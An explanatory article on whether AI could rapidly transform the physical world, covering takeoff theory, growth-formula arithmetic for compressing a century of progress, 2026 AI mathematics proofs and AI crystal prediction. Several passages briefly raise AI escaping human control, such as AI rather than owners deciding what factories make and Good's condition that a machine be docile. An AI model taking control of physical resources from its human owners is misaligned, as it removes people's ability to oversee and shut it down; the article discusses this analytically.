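# Rapid transformation after an AI breakthrough: fusion power, new materials and control of physical resources

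## The claim that AI could remake the physical world quickly

Some researchers and writers expect the physical world to change faster than it ever has, soon after artificial intelligence (AI) surpasses human scientists. In the strong form of the scenario, AI makes a century's worth of discoveries within weeks and uses them to produce its own energy, materials and machines. It soon no longer needs the mines, factories and power stations that people run. Many versions of the scenario include fusion reactors and robots that build robots. In milder versions, the discoveries take years or a decade. Writers on AI call this period a takeoff, meaning the time AI takes to go from roughly human level to far beyond it, in either its abilities or its effects on the world.

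Serious people hold views close to the strong version. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) quotes the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who expects a large population of superhuman AI systems to invent new technologies radically faster than people could. Cotra thinks that a year or two into the process, they will probably have near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology, meaning proposed machines that would build objects by placing atoms or molecules precisely.

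The scenario combines three claims, and any one of them could be false even if the others are true. The first is that AI will make scientific discoveries and produce new designs many times faster than humans do. The second is that the plants and machines in those designs will be built quickly. The third is that the AI, rather than the companies and governments that own the plants, will decide what they make. A correct design for a fusion reactor could wait years while crews pour concrete and test components. Building could also speed up without new discoveries, if robots copied factories that engineers already know how to build. And a world full of automated factories might still answer to human owners who can cut the power. Evidence that AI is good at discovery therefore doesn't by itself show that it will soon run the steel industry.

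### Where the idea comes from

The mathematician I. J. Good, who had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team, made the core argument twice. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959), he imagined a machine that could design a better machine. An "explosion" would follow, people would hand every problem of science and technology to machines, and nobody would need to work. His better-known version, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can.

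Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make. *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's online essay series *Situational Awareness*, opens with this passage and ends the quotation there. The fuller quotation on the reading site Bookmate adds that the machine must be "docile enough to tell us" how to keep it under control, so Good already treated control as a separate condition. His inference also covers only the design of better machines, not how long they take to build or where their parts come from.

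Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, extended the argument to technology in general. *Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2009) describes an AI that improves itself in ever shorter cycles until it reaches radical superintelligence, perhaps within weeks or hours. It could then quickly develop "all sorts of theoretically possible technologies", including advanced molecular manufacturing, weapons of all kinds and self-replicating probes that colonise space. In a passage reproduced by the businessman Vikas Shah, Bostrom describes a "telescoping of the future", in which developments that once seemed millennia away arrive soon after machine intelligence does. However, the 2009 essay applies "weeks, hours" only to the jump in intelligence. Bostrom says the technologies would be developed "quickly" because inventing them would happen on compressed timescales, but this does not account for the time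 needed to build them.

In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) assume that superintelligence would speed the approach to "technological maturity", meaning economic productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum. They think economic growth rates could plausibly rise by several orders of magnitude. They state that they are not arguing for these premises and do not claim to have enough evidence for them. Instead, the paper examines what good policy would look like if the premises were true.

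Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gives a milder and more detailed picture in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. His timeline starts when "powerful AI" exists, which he defines as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. Millions of copies would run at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed, and they could direct laboratory equipment and robots despite having no bodies. His main prediction, which the blog post *Dario Amodei on powerful AI* (2024) quotes, is that such AI would fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. He calls this the "compressed 21st century".

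Amodei uses an economic idea, the marginal return to an input, to explain why millions of geniuses would speed up progress only tenfold. An air force short of planes gains little from more pilots, and extra intelligence likewise adds less and less once something else is scarce. Cells and animals grow at their own speed, and many experiments have to wait for the result of the one before. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them. Some systems are chaotic, so even much greater intelligence couldn't predict them much further ahead. Laws, clinical trials and people's habits also slow progress, and physics sets limits that nothing can change. Amodei therefore rejects the idea of an instant "Singularity". He just as firmly rejects the view that very capable AI would add little, because he thinks intelligent agents gradually find ways around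 most of the obstacles, for instance by developing an in vitro test to replace an animal test.

Amodei's evidence that intelligence is often the scarce input comes from the history of biology. Scientists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune mechanism behind CRISPR, the gene-editing technique, but took another 25 years to realize they could repurpose it. Small groups, often made up of the same people, make many of the great discoveries. That suggests skill was the limit, and Amodei thinks many more talented researchers could raise the rate of such discoveries tenfold or more. The argument is reasonable for biology, but the essay mentions robotics, manufacturing and energy only as further uses of powerful AI and does not examine them. Applying the tenfold figure to power plants or chip factories would therefore need a separate argument.

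### Three explosions and a way to measure them

Writers on AI takeoff distinguish three self-reinforcing processes. An **intelligence explosion** is AI progress that speeds up because AI does the research that improves AI. A **technology explosion** is a large, lasting rise in the pace of technological progress caused by AI research labour. An **industrial explosion** is rapid growth of physical production once machines can build more machines without human labour.

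80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* explains how one feedback loop could set off the next. Whether an intelligence explosion can run on software alone depends largely on how much AI algorithms improve when developers double the research effort on them and keep the number of chips fixed. If the algorithms at least double in quality, the same chips can run at least twice as much effective research labour, which can produce the next doubling. If quality rises by less than that, each round adds less than the last and the process fades. Chips offer a second route, because more chips can run more AI workers, whose earnings pay for still more chips.

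A large enough population of AI researchers would then turn to other sciences. Mathematics can proceed entirely on computers, but chemistry and engineering also need physical work, and a shortage of labor to do it would soon make robotics enormously profitable. Without robots, 80,000 Hours expects the process to fizzle out, perhaps with everyone having 100 PhDs to check every tiny decision. Robots would remove a limit that has always held economies back, which is that a country can build twice as many factories but can't double its workforce at will. With robots it could do both, and doubling workers, tools and factories together roughly doubles output, including the output of new robots.

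Advances in physical industry could in turn speed up AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research institute Forethought, describes an industrial base that extracts materials, builds power plants and produces more chips, which are used to train the AI that controls its robots. Robots could also run experiments that AI scientists would otherwise have to wait for. According to the paper, a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not, but it would be uneven. Mathematics, computer science and computational biology would speed up most, while drug development and high-energy physics would lag because their experiments are slow or expensive.

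Those who accept all three loops still disagree about the order and the pace. In the faster view that 80,000 Hours describes, better algorithms drive an intelligence explosion lasting 3 to 12 months, and industry accelerates afterwards. In the slower view, chips and robots matter more than algorithms, and all three explosions build gradually over 5 to 20 years. Neither view involves a century of discovery within weeks, so a reader could accept either and still doubt the strong scenario.

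Such claims are usually compared by **doubling time**, the time a stock, such as robots or power plants, takes to double. At a steady, continuously compounding growth rate *r*, the doubling time is 0.69 divided by *r*. An economy growing at 3% a year doubles in about 23 years, and one growing at 30% doubles in about 2.3 years. Ten doublings would turn 1,000 robots that can build more robots into 1,024,000. This would take ten years if the doubling time were a year, or ten months if it were a month. BCG Henderson Institute's *Deep Utopia with Nick Bostrom* quotes Bostrom discussing scenarios in which the economy doubles "every few months". An economy that doubled every three months would be 16 times as large after a year.

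Doubling time doesn't include the time needed before the first doubling can begin. Someone must first invent a robot that can do the work, find its faults and build the first factory that runs without people. A doubling time of one month is consistent with those steps taking one year or thirty.

### Where AI stands in December 2026

The most striking recent achievements are in mathematics. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that the proof runs to roughly 17 million lines of code. Two weeks later OpenAI released six papers claiming to disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which would take only one counterexample. *OpenAI's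 four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (GeekRadar, 2026) recounts a public build report according to which the proof-checking program Lean accepted OpenAI's proof of a counterexample. AI also helps to build AI. *Behind the Curtain* (Axios, 2026) reports that by January it was doing 90% of the programming for Anthropic's products, including its models. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls Anthropic's newest public model "almost" AGI (artificial general intelligence, usually taken to mean AI able to do the cognitive work people do, at a competitive cost), but his definition covers only tasks done on a computer and expressly excludes the physical world. Models still fall short even on office work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six leading models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard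 Epoch sets for an employee. These achievements strongly support the claim that AI can make discovery fast in mathematics, where a proof needs no laboratory, but they are much weaker evidence about fields that need one.

### Asking about one technology at a time

In July 2026 Epoch AI complained that people had thought hard about how good AI might become but very little about how difficult particular technologies are to develop. Epoch finds it quite plausible that automating AI research would produce AI far more capable than human experts. It is less sure that a shortage of extremely capable workers is the main obstacle to nanotechnology. The difficulty also depends on the technology itself, since a nuclear weapon is much harder to develop than an axe no matter who does the work.

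Epoch's remedy has three steps:

1. Choose a technology and define it concretely. Epoch's example is an interstellar probe that lands in a new star system, builds copies of itself from local materials and launches them onward at a large fraction of the speed of light.
2. State what the AI can do. One might assume AI workers that can replace any remote employee, each running on a single H100, a widely used AI chip. One might instead specify how many workers there are, how fast they think and what machinery they can operate.
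3. Estimate how long that AI would need to develop the technology, or what resources it would use.

The first of three objections Epoch answers is that others have already done this work. Economists have modelled AI's effect on gross domestic product (GDP), but a hundredfold rise in GDP would not show whether people had reached the stars or learned to upload a brain. Others point to fruit flies, whose populations can double in days. This proves that physical things can copy themselves fast, but Epoch considers it weak evidence about machines. The most similar existing work is **exploratory engineering**, which sets out a detailed, physically plausible route to a technology that nobody can yet build. Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg did this for self-copying probes. Using a published design from the 1980s and a procedure for taking planets apart, they argued that humanity could, within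 decades, launch a project to colonise the whole reachable universe. Epoch wants similar work that includes explicit assumptions about AI. It knows of one public example, Damon Binder's design for a solar power system that abundant robot labour could double in weeks.

To the objection that the future is too uncertain for such exercises, Epoch replies with two successes. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky argued that rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before one first got there. His rocket equation shows why he could be confident so early:

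Δ*v* = *u* ln(*m*₀ / *m*₁)

Here Δ*v* is the speed the rocket gains, *u* is the speed of its exhaust, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are its mass before and after burning its fuel. To gain 8 kilometres per second, a rocket must start about 7.4 times as heavy as it ends if its exhaust moves at 4 kilometres per second, and nearly 3,000 times as heavy if its exhaust moves at 1 kilometre per second. Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid hydrogen and oxygen would work as propellants but gunpowder would not. Arthur C. Clarke, Epoch's other example, proposed relaying radio, television and telephone signals through three satellites at fixed points above the equator, about 19 years before such satellites were in use.

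Epoch admits that it selected these cases to make its point, and that the record might look far worse if we could see all the failed attempts. Tsiolkovsky and Clarke were right about what was possible, and Epoch says in their defence that it is easier to show a plausible route than to predict when it will be achieved. But the third step of Epoch's own procedure is to estimate a time, and these two successes are no evidence that anyone can do that well.

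The last objection is that nobody can model a superintelligence, any more than a beginner at chess can predict a grandmaster's moves. Epoch responds by modeling something weaker, a billion AI systems that are each at least as good as the top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. If these systems could build molecular nanotechnology within a few years, a billion smarter ones could too. If they fail, smarter systems might still succeed, but the exercise will have shown which extra ability would make the difference, and people can argue about that.

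Each of the following cases, from new materials and fusion power to the control of mines and factories, covers what still has to be discovered, what has to be tested in the real world, what has to be built, and how long each of these takes.

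## A century of progress in a decade, or in weeks: the arithmetic

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, bases its forecast of a century's progress within a decade on a formula from growth economics. The formula links the speed of technological progress to the amount of research being done, and the paper applies it to a forecast of how much research AI could add. The same formula can test the bolder claim, which the paper doesn't make, that a century of progress would fit into weeks. Both results depend heavily on the assumption that enough thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments.

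### How the formula works

growth rate of *A* = *α* × *S*^λ × *A*^(−β)

*A* is the level of technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse measure it by total factor productivity, which is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and equipment. *S* is research effort, the total quantity of human and AI research labour, adjusted for skill. The constant *α* only sets the units. The exponents λ and β represent two kinds of diminishing returns.

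The exponent λ is 0.75 and represents duplicated work. When more people do research at the same time, more of them repeat what somebody else is doing, so a hundred times as many researchers make progress only about 32 times faster (100^0.75). The 0.75 comes from the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, and MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that it is hard to estimate. They cite Ekerdt and Wu (2024), who argue that about half of the apparent duplication is a fall in average ability, because the most able people become researchers first and each expansion brings in weaker ones. Copies of an AI model don't get worse as their number grows, so λ could be closer to 1 for them.

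The exponent β is 2.4 and represents ideas getting harder to find. Each time technology doubles, the growth rate from the same research effort falls by a factor of 2^2.4, or about 5.3. The evidence comes from Bloom and colleagues, who found roughly 20 times as many effective researchers worldwide in 2020 as in 1930, while technology advanced at about the same rate throughout.

If research effort grows by 4% a year, as it roughly has since 1930, the formula gives a long-run growth rate of 0.75 × 4% ÷ 2.4, or 1.25% a year. A hundred years at that rate multiplies *A* by about 3.5, which is all "a century of progress" means here. The figure is an average over the whole economy, so an economy could reach it without building a fusion reactor.

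Research gets harder as technology advances. On the same numbers, when technology has risen 3.5-fold, ideas are 3.5^2.4, or about 20, times harder to find. Because of duplication, keeping up the original pace takes 20^(4/3), or about 55, times the effort. Research effort growing 4% a year rises by about that much over a century, and the same increase is needed however quickly the century's progress happens.

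### A century in ten years

For progress to go ten times faster, research effort must first rise by a factor of 10^(4/3), or about 21.5. Ideas then become harder to find at ten times the current rate, so effort must grow by 40% a year instead of 4% to hold the new pace. MacAskill and Moorhouse compound that growth once a year for ten years, multiply the result by 21.5, and find that effort must rise about 620-fold in total. With continuous compounding, the ten years of growth multiply effort by 55, as above, and the total is nearly 1,200-fold.

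An overnight 21.5-fold jump in effort is unrealistic, so they also estimate how fast effort would have to grow if it grew smoothly. They find that it would have to double roughly every year, which comes to 1,024 times over the decade. (An exact solution of the equation gives about 2,700 times.) Their text gives the increase as "600 or more" in one place and roughly 1,000 in another. These differences matter little, because the amount of effort they expect is thousands of times larger.

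That expectation rests on trends from early 2025. Each year, the computing power available for running AI models was growing about 2.5-fold, and the cost of running a model of given ability was falling about tenfold. Together, these trends would multiply the number of AI researchers of a given skill by about 25 a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse then consider two scenarios for how fast AI research effort would grow in the decade after it matches the human total.

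In the conservative scenario, AI reaches that point only after power shortages have stopped training runs from growing, and it doesn't set off self-reinforcing improvement in its own software. Algorithms still become 2.5 times as efficient each year and the computing power for running them doubles, so research effort grows fivefold a year and 10 million-fold over the decade. In the aggressive scenario, training runs keep growing and AI does speed up its own improvement, which the two authors consider about as likely as not. Research effort then grows 25-fold a year, or about 100 trillion-fold over the decade. A later passage of the paper gives the low end as 10 billion instead of 10 million, without explaining the change.

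They calculate that even the conservative scenario would deliver more than 300 years of progress in the decade. An exact solution gives about 280. Both figures are well above a century, but the formula so far assumes that research requires only thought.

MacAskill and Moorhouse correct for this in a footnote. They split research effort into cognitive labour, *C*, and physical inputs, *P*, which include work at the laboratory bench as well as equipment:

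*S* = *C*^0.7 × *P*^0.3

The 0.7 comes from US National Science Foundation data, in which labour accounts for about 70% of spending on research and development. If laboratories don't grow at all, cognitive effort has to supply the whole increase, and 620 becomes 620^(1/0.7), or nearly 10,000. This matches their main text, where they raise the requirement from 1,000 to 10,000 to be cautious. The conservative forecast is a thousand times larger than that.

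The table shows how long a century of progress would take at the two growth rates, starting when AI research effort equals today's human effort. The times come from solving the formula and do not appear in the paper.

| AI research effort grows | First century, thought alone | Each later century, thought alone | First century, laboratories fixed | Each later century, laboratories fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
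| 5 times a year | 5.5 years | 2.5 years | 7.4 years | 3.6 years |
| 25 times a year | 3.0 years | 1.2 years | 4.1 years | 1.8 years |

On these assumptions, the forecast of a century of progress in a decade holds by a wide margin, but no entry comes close to ten weeks.

### A century in ten weeks

This illustration applies the formula to a case MacAskill and Moorhouse do not consider, a century of progress in ten weeks. A century has about 5,200 weeks, so progress must be 520 times faster than normal. At the start, this takes 520^(4/3), or about 4,200, times today's research effort. By the end, ideas are harder to find and the effort must be another 55 times greater, or about 230,000 times today's. If physical inputs stay fixed with their 30% share, cognitive effort must be 230,000^(1/0.7), or about 45 million, times today's.

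That total is several times more than the conservative forecast for the whole decade, but far less than the aggressive one. Even so, the aggressive scenario wouldn't reach the ten-week century after a few years. In this formula, every advance makes the next one harder, so sustaining a high speed requires continued growth in effort, not just a high level of it. To hold a pace of 520 with fixed laboratories, cognitive effort would have to grow about 300-fold during the ten weeks. At 25-fold a year, it wouldn't even double in that time. Effort would also take five and a half years to reach 45 million times its starting level, and the first century of progress would have ended more than a year earlier.

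Only a sudden jump in research effort would produce a century of progress in ten weeks. This might happen if an enormous number of chips were switched from other work to research, or if AI software improved a millionfold within days, as in Bostrom's scenario of an AI that reaches superintelligence in weeks or hours. If effort jumped once and then stayed level, it would have to rise about 50,000-fold, or 5 million-fold with fixed laboratories, and most of the progress would come in the first few weeks. The formula doesn't rule this out, but it does imply that if the intelligence explosion lasted a year or more, which 80,000 Hours describes as the upper end of the faster view, the first century of progress would take at least about as long.

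Delays that hardly matter today would also matter a great deal. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention that the US Food and Drug Administration must announce its advisory committee meetings at least 15 days ahead. At 520 times the normal pace, 21 years of progress would happen in those 15 days.

### Can thinking replace experiments?

The figure of 45 million depends on assuming that more of one input can always make up for less of the other, as it can in the Cobb–Douglas formula *C*^0.7 × *P*^0.3. Under this formula, a laboratory that lost half its equipment and bench staff could keep up its pace with 35% more thinking. If it lost all but a millionth of them, it would need only about 370 times as much thinking. This is hard to believe of drug trials, or of any field where researchers don't know what will happen until they try it.

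The **elasticity of substitution** measures how easily one input can replace another. Strictly, it is the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs changes when their relative price changes by 1% and users choose the cheapest mix. It equals 1 in the Cobb–Douglas case, and at 0 no replacement is possible. A value of 0.5 is what one gets from a simple timetable. Suppose a project takes seven months of thinking followed by three months of experiments. If AI makes the thinking instantaneous, the project still takes three months, so it goes 3.3 times faster and no amount of further thinking helps. As a formula:

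*S* = 1 / (0.7/*C* + 0.3/*P*)

With *P* fixed at 1 and *C* unlimited, *S* rises to 1/0.3, or 3.3. After the deduction for duplicated work, technology at first advances 3.3^0.75, or about 2.5, times as fast as before, then slows as ideas get harder to find. Changing this one assumption makes the target, which previously required 45 million, impossible to reach.

A decade also looks too short. If laboratories kept growing 4% a year and thinking were free and unlimited, a century of progress would still take about 72 years. Fitting it into ten years at a steady pace would require the world's physical research capacity to grow roughly 350-fold. That might happen if robots could build and staff laboratories, but then the speed of science would depend on how fast robots could be made.

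Labour's 70% share of research spending today is compatible with an elasticity of 1, 0.5 or almost anything else. MacAskill and Moorhouse don't offer an estimate of the elasticity.

They do report another way of modelling the problem, which they credit to the economist Phil Trammell. Some research tasks are easy to divide among many workers and some are not. A growing population of AI researchers would take on the divisible tasks first, until almost nothing useful remained except waiting for experiments that have to follow one another. Trammell's variant replaces the power of *S* with a logarithm:

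growth rate of *A* = *θ* × ln(*S*)

Here *θ* is a constant, and the units of *S* are chosen so that a 1% increase in effort today still speeds up progress by 0.75%, as in the original formula. Multiplying effort by 10 million then raises growth from 1.5% a year to 19.6%, about 13 times the normal pace. This calculation leaves out the fact that ideas get harder to find. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that the case for a century in a decade "no longer seems clear" on this model, especially once that difficulty is included.

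The case for a century of progress in a decade looks weaker still if effort grows gradually, because the pace reaches 13 times normal only at the end. If effort grows fivefold a year, Trammell's variant gives about 70 years of progress in the decade. Adding the 2.4 exponent cuts this to about 35. Science would still move 3.5 times as fast as it does now, a large speedup by historical standards. A century of progress in ten weeks becomes absurd. Even if ideas got no harder to find, a pace 520 times normal would take about 10^300 times today's effort, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms.

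MacAskill and Moorhouse have several replies to the worry about experiments. One is that overall progress is an average, so mathematics and other fast fields could supply a century's worth even if medicine and particle physics stood still. This is correct, but it makes the forecast less relevant to reactors and factories, since a century of average progress might include very little progress on either. They note in a footnote that the averaging isn't straightforward. A field that becomes hugely productive can shrink as a share of the economy if people don't want much more of what it makes, as American farming did. Proving theorems a thousand times faster might therefore add very little to *A*.

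They also expect AI to get more out of existing data and to replace some tests with simulations, such as in biochemistry, robotics and the study of new materials. Their best example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which has produced more than 200 million structures. They estimate that laboratory methods would have needed 80 years and 300 billion hours of research to match what AlphaFold did in one year. AlphaFold did replace experiments on a huge scale, but it learned from protein structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring, and few other fields have a comparable collection. Experiments also still reveal details that its predictions leave out, such as how other molecules attach to a protein.

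Experiments could also be chosen far better. If laboratory time were the scarce input, it would make sense to spend the equivalent of millions of years of human thought on designing each experiment and analysing the results. Most scientists run experiments that turn out to be uninformative, so there is surely something to gain, though nobody knows whether it is a factor of 2 or 200. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that people could move from desk work to running experiments under AI direction, with robots taking over later. This would increase *P* instead of replacing it, and training the people and building the robots would take time.

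General relativity is their example of how far thought alone can go. Einstein developed it mostly through mathematics and thought experiments, concentrating on one problem for years. But astronomers had to wait for a solar eclipse in 1919 to test whether the sun bends starlight as he predicted.

These replies are much stronger for ten years than for ten weeks, because how easily thinking replaces experiments depends on how long researchers have to rearrange their work. In a decade they can develop a new test, build the instrument it needs and collect the data for a good simulation, much as Amodei expects intelligent agents to find ways around most obstacles. In ten weeks they mostly have the samples and instruments they started with. The elasticity could be near 1 over the longer period and well under 0.5 over the shorter one, so someone can consistently believe that a century of progress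 could happen in a decade but not in weeks.

### Mathematics, where no experiment is needed

Mathematics needs almost no physical inputs except computers, which makes it the formula's most favourable case, and the autumn of 2026 has provided a test. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math's 'Millennium Problems'* (2026) reports that an unreleased model took 88 hours. On 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and the New York University professor Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger result on the same problem, but it got little attention because Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis the same day.

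According to MoveTheNeedle.news, Alpöge steered the search for the Riemann proof from a simpler mathematical setting towards one where two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. He published the proof in the proof-checking language Lean. On the day of the announcement, Yates (2026) pointed out in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that a Lean check doesn't establish whether the statement in the code is the classical conjecture. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that by the next day, independent mathematicians had run the proof through several checking programs, and two organisations that support Lean and its mathematical library had endorsed it as a proof of the classical conjecture.

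Understanding the proof will take longer. Alpöge tried to produce a version for human readers, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) concludes that mathematicians now know the hypothesis is true without knowing how or why.

Two weeks later, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture was that any smooth space that can be matched continuously with the four-dimensional sphere can also be matched with it smoothly, meaning without sudden kinks in either direction. The model constructed a sphere for which no smooth match exists. OpenAI released two proofs, as Morrison (2026) explains in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* One follows a programme that Morrison, a former research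 mathematician, helped develop, and uses objects called lasagna modules that Morrison and two colleagues defined. That proof has no Lean version yet. The other proof takes a different route, and Lean has checked it. OpenAI also claims that there are infinitely many such spheres, but GeekRadar notes that the checked theorem does not cover this claim.

A less famous project gives the best measure of speed, because people had done part of the same job before. The classification of finite simple groups is a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 100 mathematicians proved it in more than 500 articles totalling roughly 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of AI agents that rewrote the whole proof as 43.1 million lines of Lean code in 24 days. The agents' work exposed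 34 noteworthy departures from the published record, the most substantial concerning a step called the Unbalanced Group Theorem. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, lists 715 papers and books behind the project and describes a plan of the proof that the team gave the agents at the start.

For comparison, 15 people once spent six years formalizing a single component, the Feit–Thompson theorem, according to *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026), a Chinese news article about a team led from Tsinghua University. With the help of AI, that team formalized four of the classification's theorems, including Feit–Thompson, between January and August 2026. The article, published on 3 September, described a complete formalization as still a huge distance away, but Axiom published one within eight weeks.

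At 520 times human speed, 24 days correspond to 34 years. Nobody knows how long people would have taken to formalize the entire classification, but 34 years is a reasonable guess, given that one component took six. AI may therefore already have reached the pace that the ten-week century requires for this kind of work, although people had already found the proof and a few dozen staff were involved. Even so, two years ago that pace would have been easy to dismiss as fantasy in any field.

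### From proofs to AI research and laboratories

What these results imply for other sciences depends on why mathematics advanced so fast. An AI system can propose a step, have Lean check it within seconds or minutes, and try again, millions of times if necessary. A failed attempt uses only some computing power. The problems were also precisely stated in advance, and some, like the four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, already had a partly developed approach to solving them.

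The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI research is similar enough to mathematics for the same rapid progress to happen there. Earlier in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. The speed of progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change. Another was a report by the evaluation organisation METR, which spent three months inside Anthropic. METR concluded that the company was progressing twice as fast on well-scoped tasks as a year earlier, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

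The philosopher Toby Ord objects that he sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities. Besides, AI companies care much less about deep theory than mathematicians do. They want methods that make training cheaper or models smarter, whether or not anyone understands why they work. A persistent search through many combinations of known ideas can find such methods, so I. J. Good's intelligence explosion would need persistence more than genius.

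Testing those methods takes chips, though, and training runs can't be checked like proofs. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, disagrees with the faster forecasts on this point. In a discussion with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, published by Patel (2026) as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil doubts that AI could improve itself over many orders of magnitude with a fixed pool of computing power and roughly fixed data. He puts the chance of an intelligence explosion that yields AI better than any human expert before 2029 at around 20%, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Their disagreement is the substitution question again, with chips and data in place of laboratories. The METR finding somewhat supports Patel's side, but an elasticity of 0.5 would also allow about a doubling of speed, so the finding doesn't yet settle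 the question.

The case for a rapid speedup is weaker in the laboratory sciences than in AI research, where experiments run on chips day and night and give results in hours or days. This autumn's progress in mathematics is strong evidence that the thinking part of a chemist's or an engineer's work could soon take almost no time. It is not evidence of how many experiments good thinking can save, because the mathematicians' work didn't involve any. If thinking took no time and nobody sped up the physical work, a field where physical work makes up 5% of the time could go 20 times faster. The speedup would be 3.3 times at 30% and only 1.7 times at 60%.

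Even choosing an easier target doesn't always help. The Navier–Stokes equations describe water and air, and the 88-hour solution settles a deep question about them, but an engineer who wants to know how a particular pump behaves must still simulate that pump and then test it. Similarly, in materials science, AI can calculate which of a million compounds ought to be stable, but someone still has to make them.

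## New materials: from computer prediction to a usable product

Since 2023, AI programs have listed hundreds of thousands of promising crystals, and chemists' attempts to make some of them show how far a calculation is from a product. A new material has to pass through five stages before anyone can build with it: predicting that it is stable, making a few grams, showing that the sample has the wanted property, showing that it lasts, and producing it by the tonne. AI has greatly sped up the first stage, and robots have begun to help with the second, but AI has had much less effect on the last two.

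### Predicting which crystals are stable

A crystal is stable if no other compound or mixture with the same overall composition has a lower energy. Suppose two metals, A and B, form the compounds A₃B and AB₃, with energies of −0.6 and −0.4 electronvolts (eV) per atom. An equal mixture of the two contains as much A as B and averages −0.5 eV per atom. A proposed compound AB with an energy of −0.55 would be stable, because turning into the mixture would take energy. At −0.45, it would tend to break up into the mixture. The lowest energy that any compound or mixture can reach at each composition forms a boundary called the **convex hull**. Compounds on the hull are stable, and those far above it tend to decompose.

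The energies come from density functional theory (DFT), which approximates how electrons behave in a material. A university laboratory can calculate a handful of compounds this way, but millions would take far too much computing time. Google DeepMind's program GNoME (graph networks for materials exploration) avoided this problem by selecting which compounds were worth the full calculation.

In *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (2023), Merchant, Batzner and colleagues trained GNoME's neural networks on about 69,000 crystals from an existing database. They generated more than a billion candidates, largely by swapping elements in known crystals, and used the networks to select those likely to be stable. They then used DFT calculations to check whether the selected structures were stable, and trained the networks again on the results. After six rounds, over 80% of the selected structures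 passed the DFT check, up from less than 6%.

The search found 2.2 million structures that were stable by the standard of earlier databases. Many were no longer stable when compared with the other new structures, and 381,000 remained on the hull after the team redrew it. This raised the number of crystals calculated to be stable from 48,000 to 421,000. 404 Media's *Is Google's AI Actually Discovering 'Millions of New Materials?'* quotes Google's description of the result as "equivalent to nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge".

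The best evidence for the list is that 736 of its 381,000 structures match crystals that other researchers made independently. That 0.2% isn't a success rate, since hardly anyone has tried to make the rest. The matches support the predictions, but chemists would have made those crystals without GNoME.

In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery*, Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) found "scant evidence" of compounds on the list that were new, credible and useful. More than 18,000 entries contain promethium, actinium or protactinium, radioactive elements that are available only in minute quantities. The two chemists also picked ten entries at random and found a known crystal with a matching structure for each. They object to calling the entries "materials", because chemists usually reserve that word for compounds that do something useful.

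Their most serious objection concerns disorder. In a real crystal, chemically similar elements such as the rare-earth metals usually share the same positions at random. The DFT calculations assume a perfectly ordered crystal at absolute zero and give each element its own position, so a known disordered compound can look like a new ordered one. Heat favours the disordered version. When two elements share a set of positions equally, random mixing lowers the free energy by *kT* ln 2 per position, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. At 1,000 °C, an ordinary temperature for making ceramics, this is about 0.076 eV. GNoME's typical error is only 0.011 eV per atom, so a calculation that is very accurate at absolute zero can still predict the wrong crystal.

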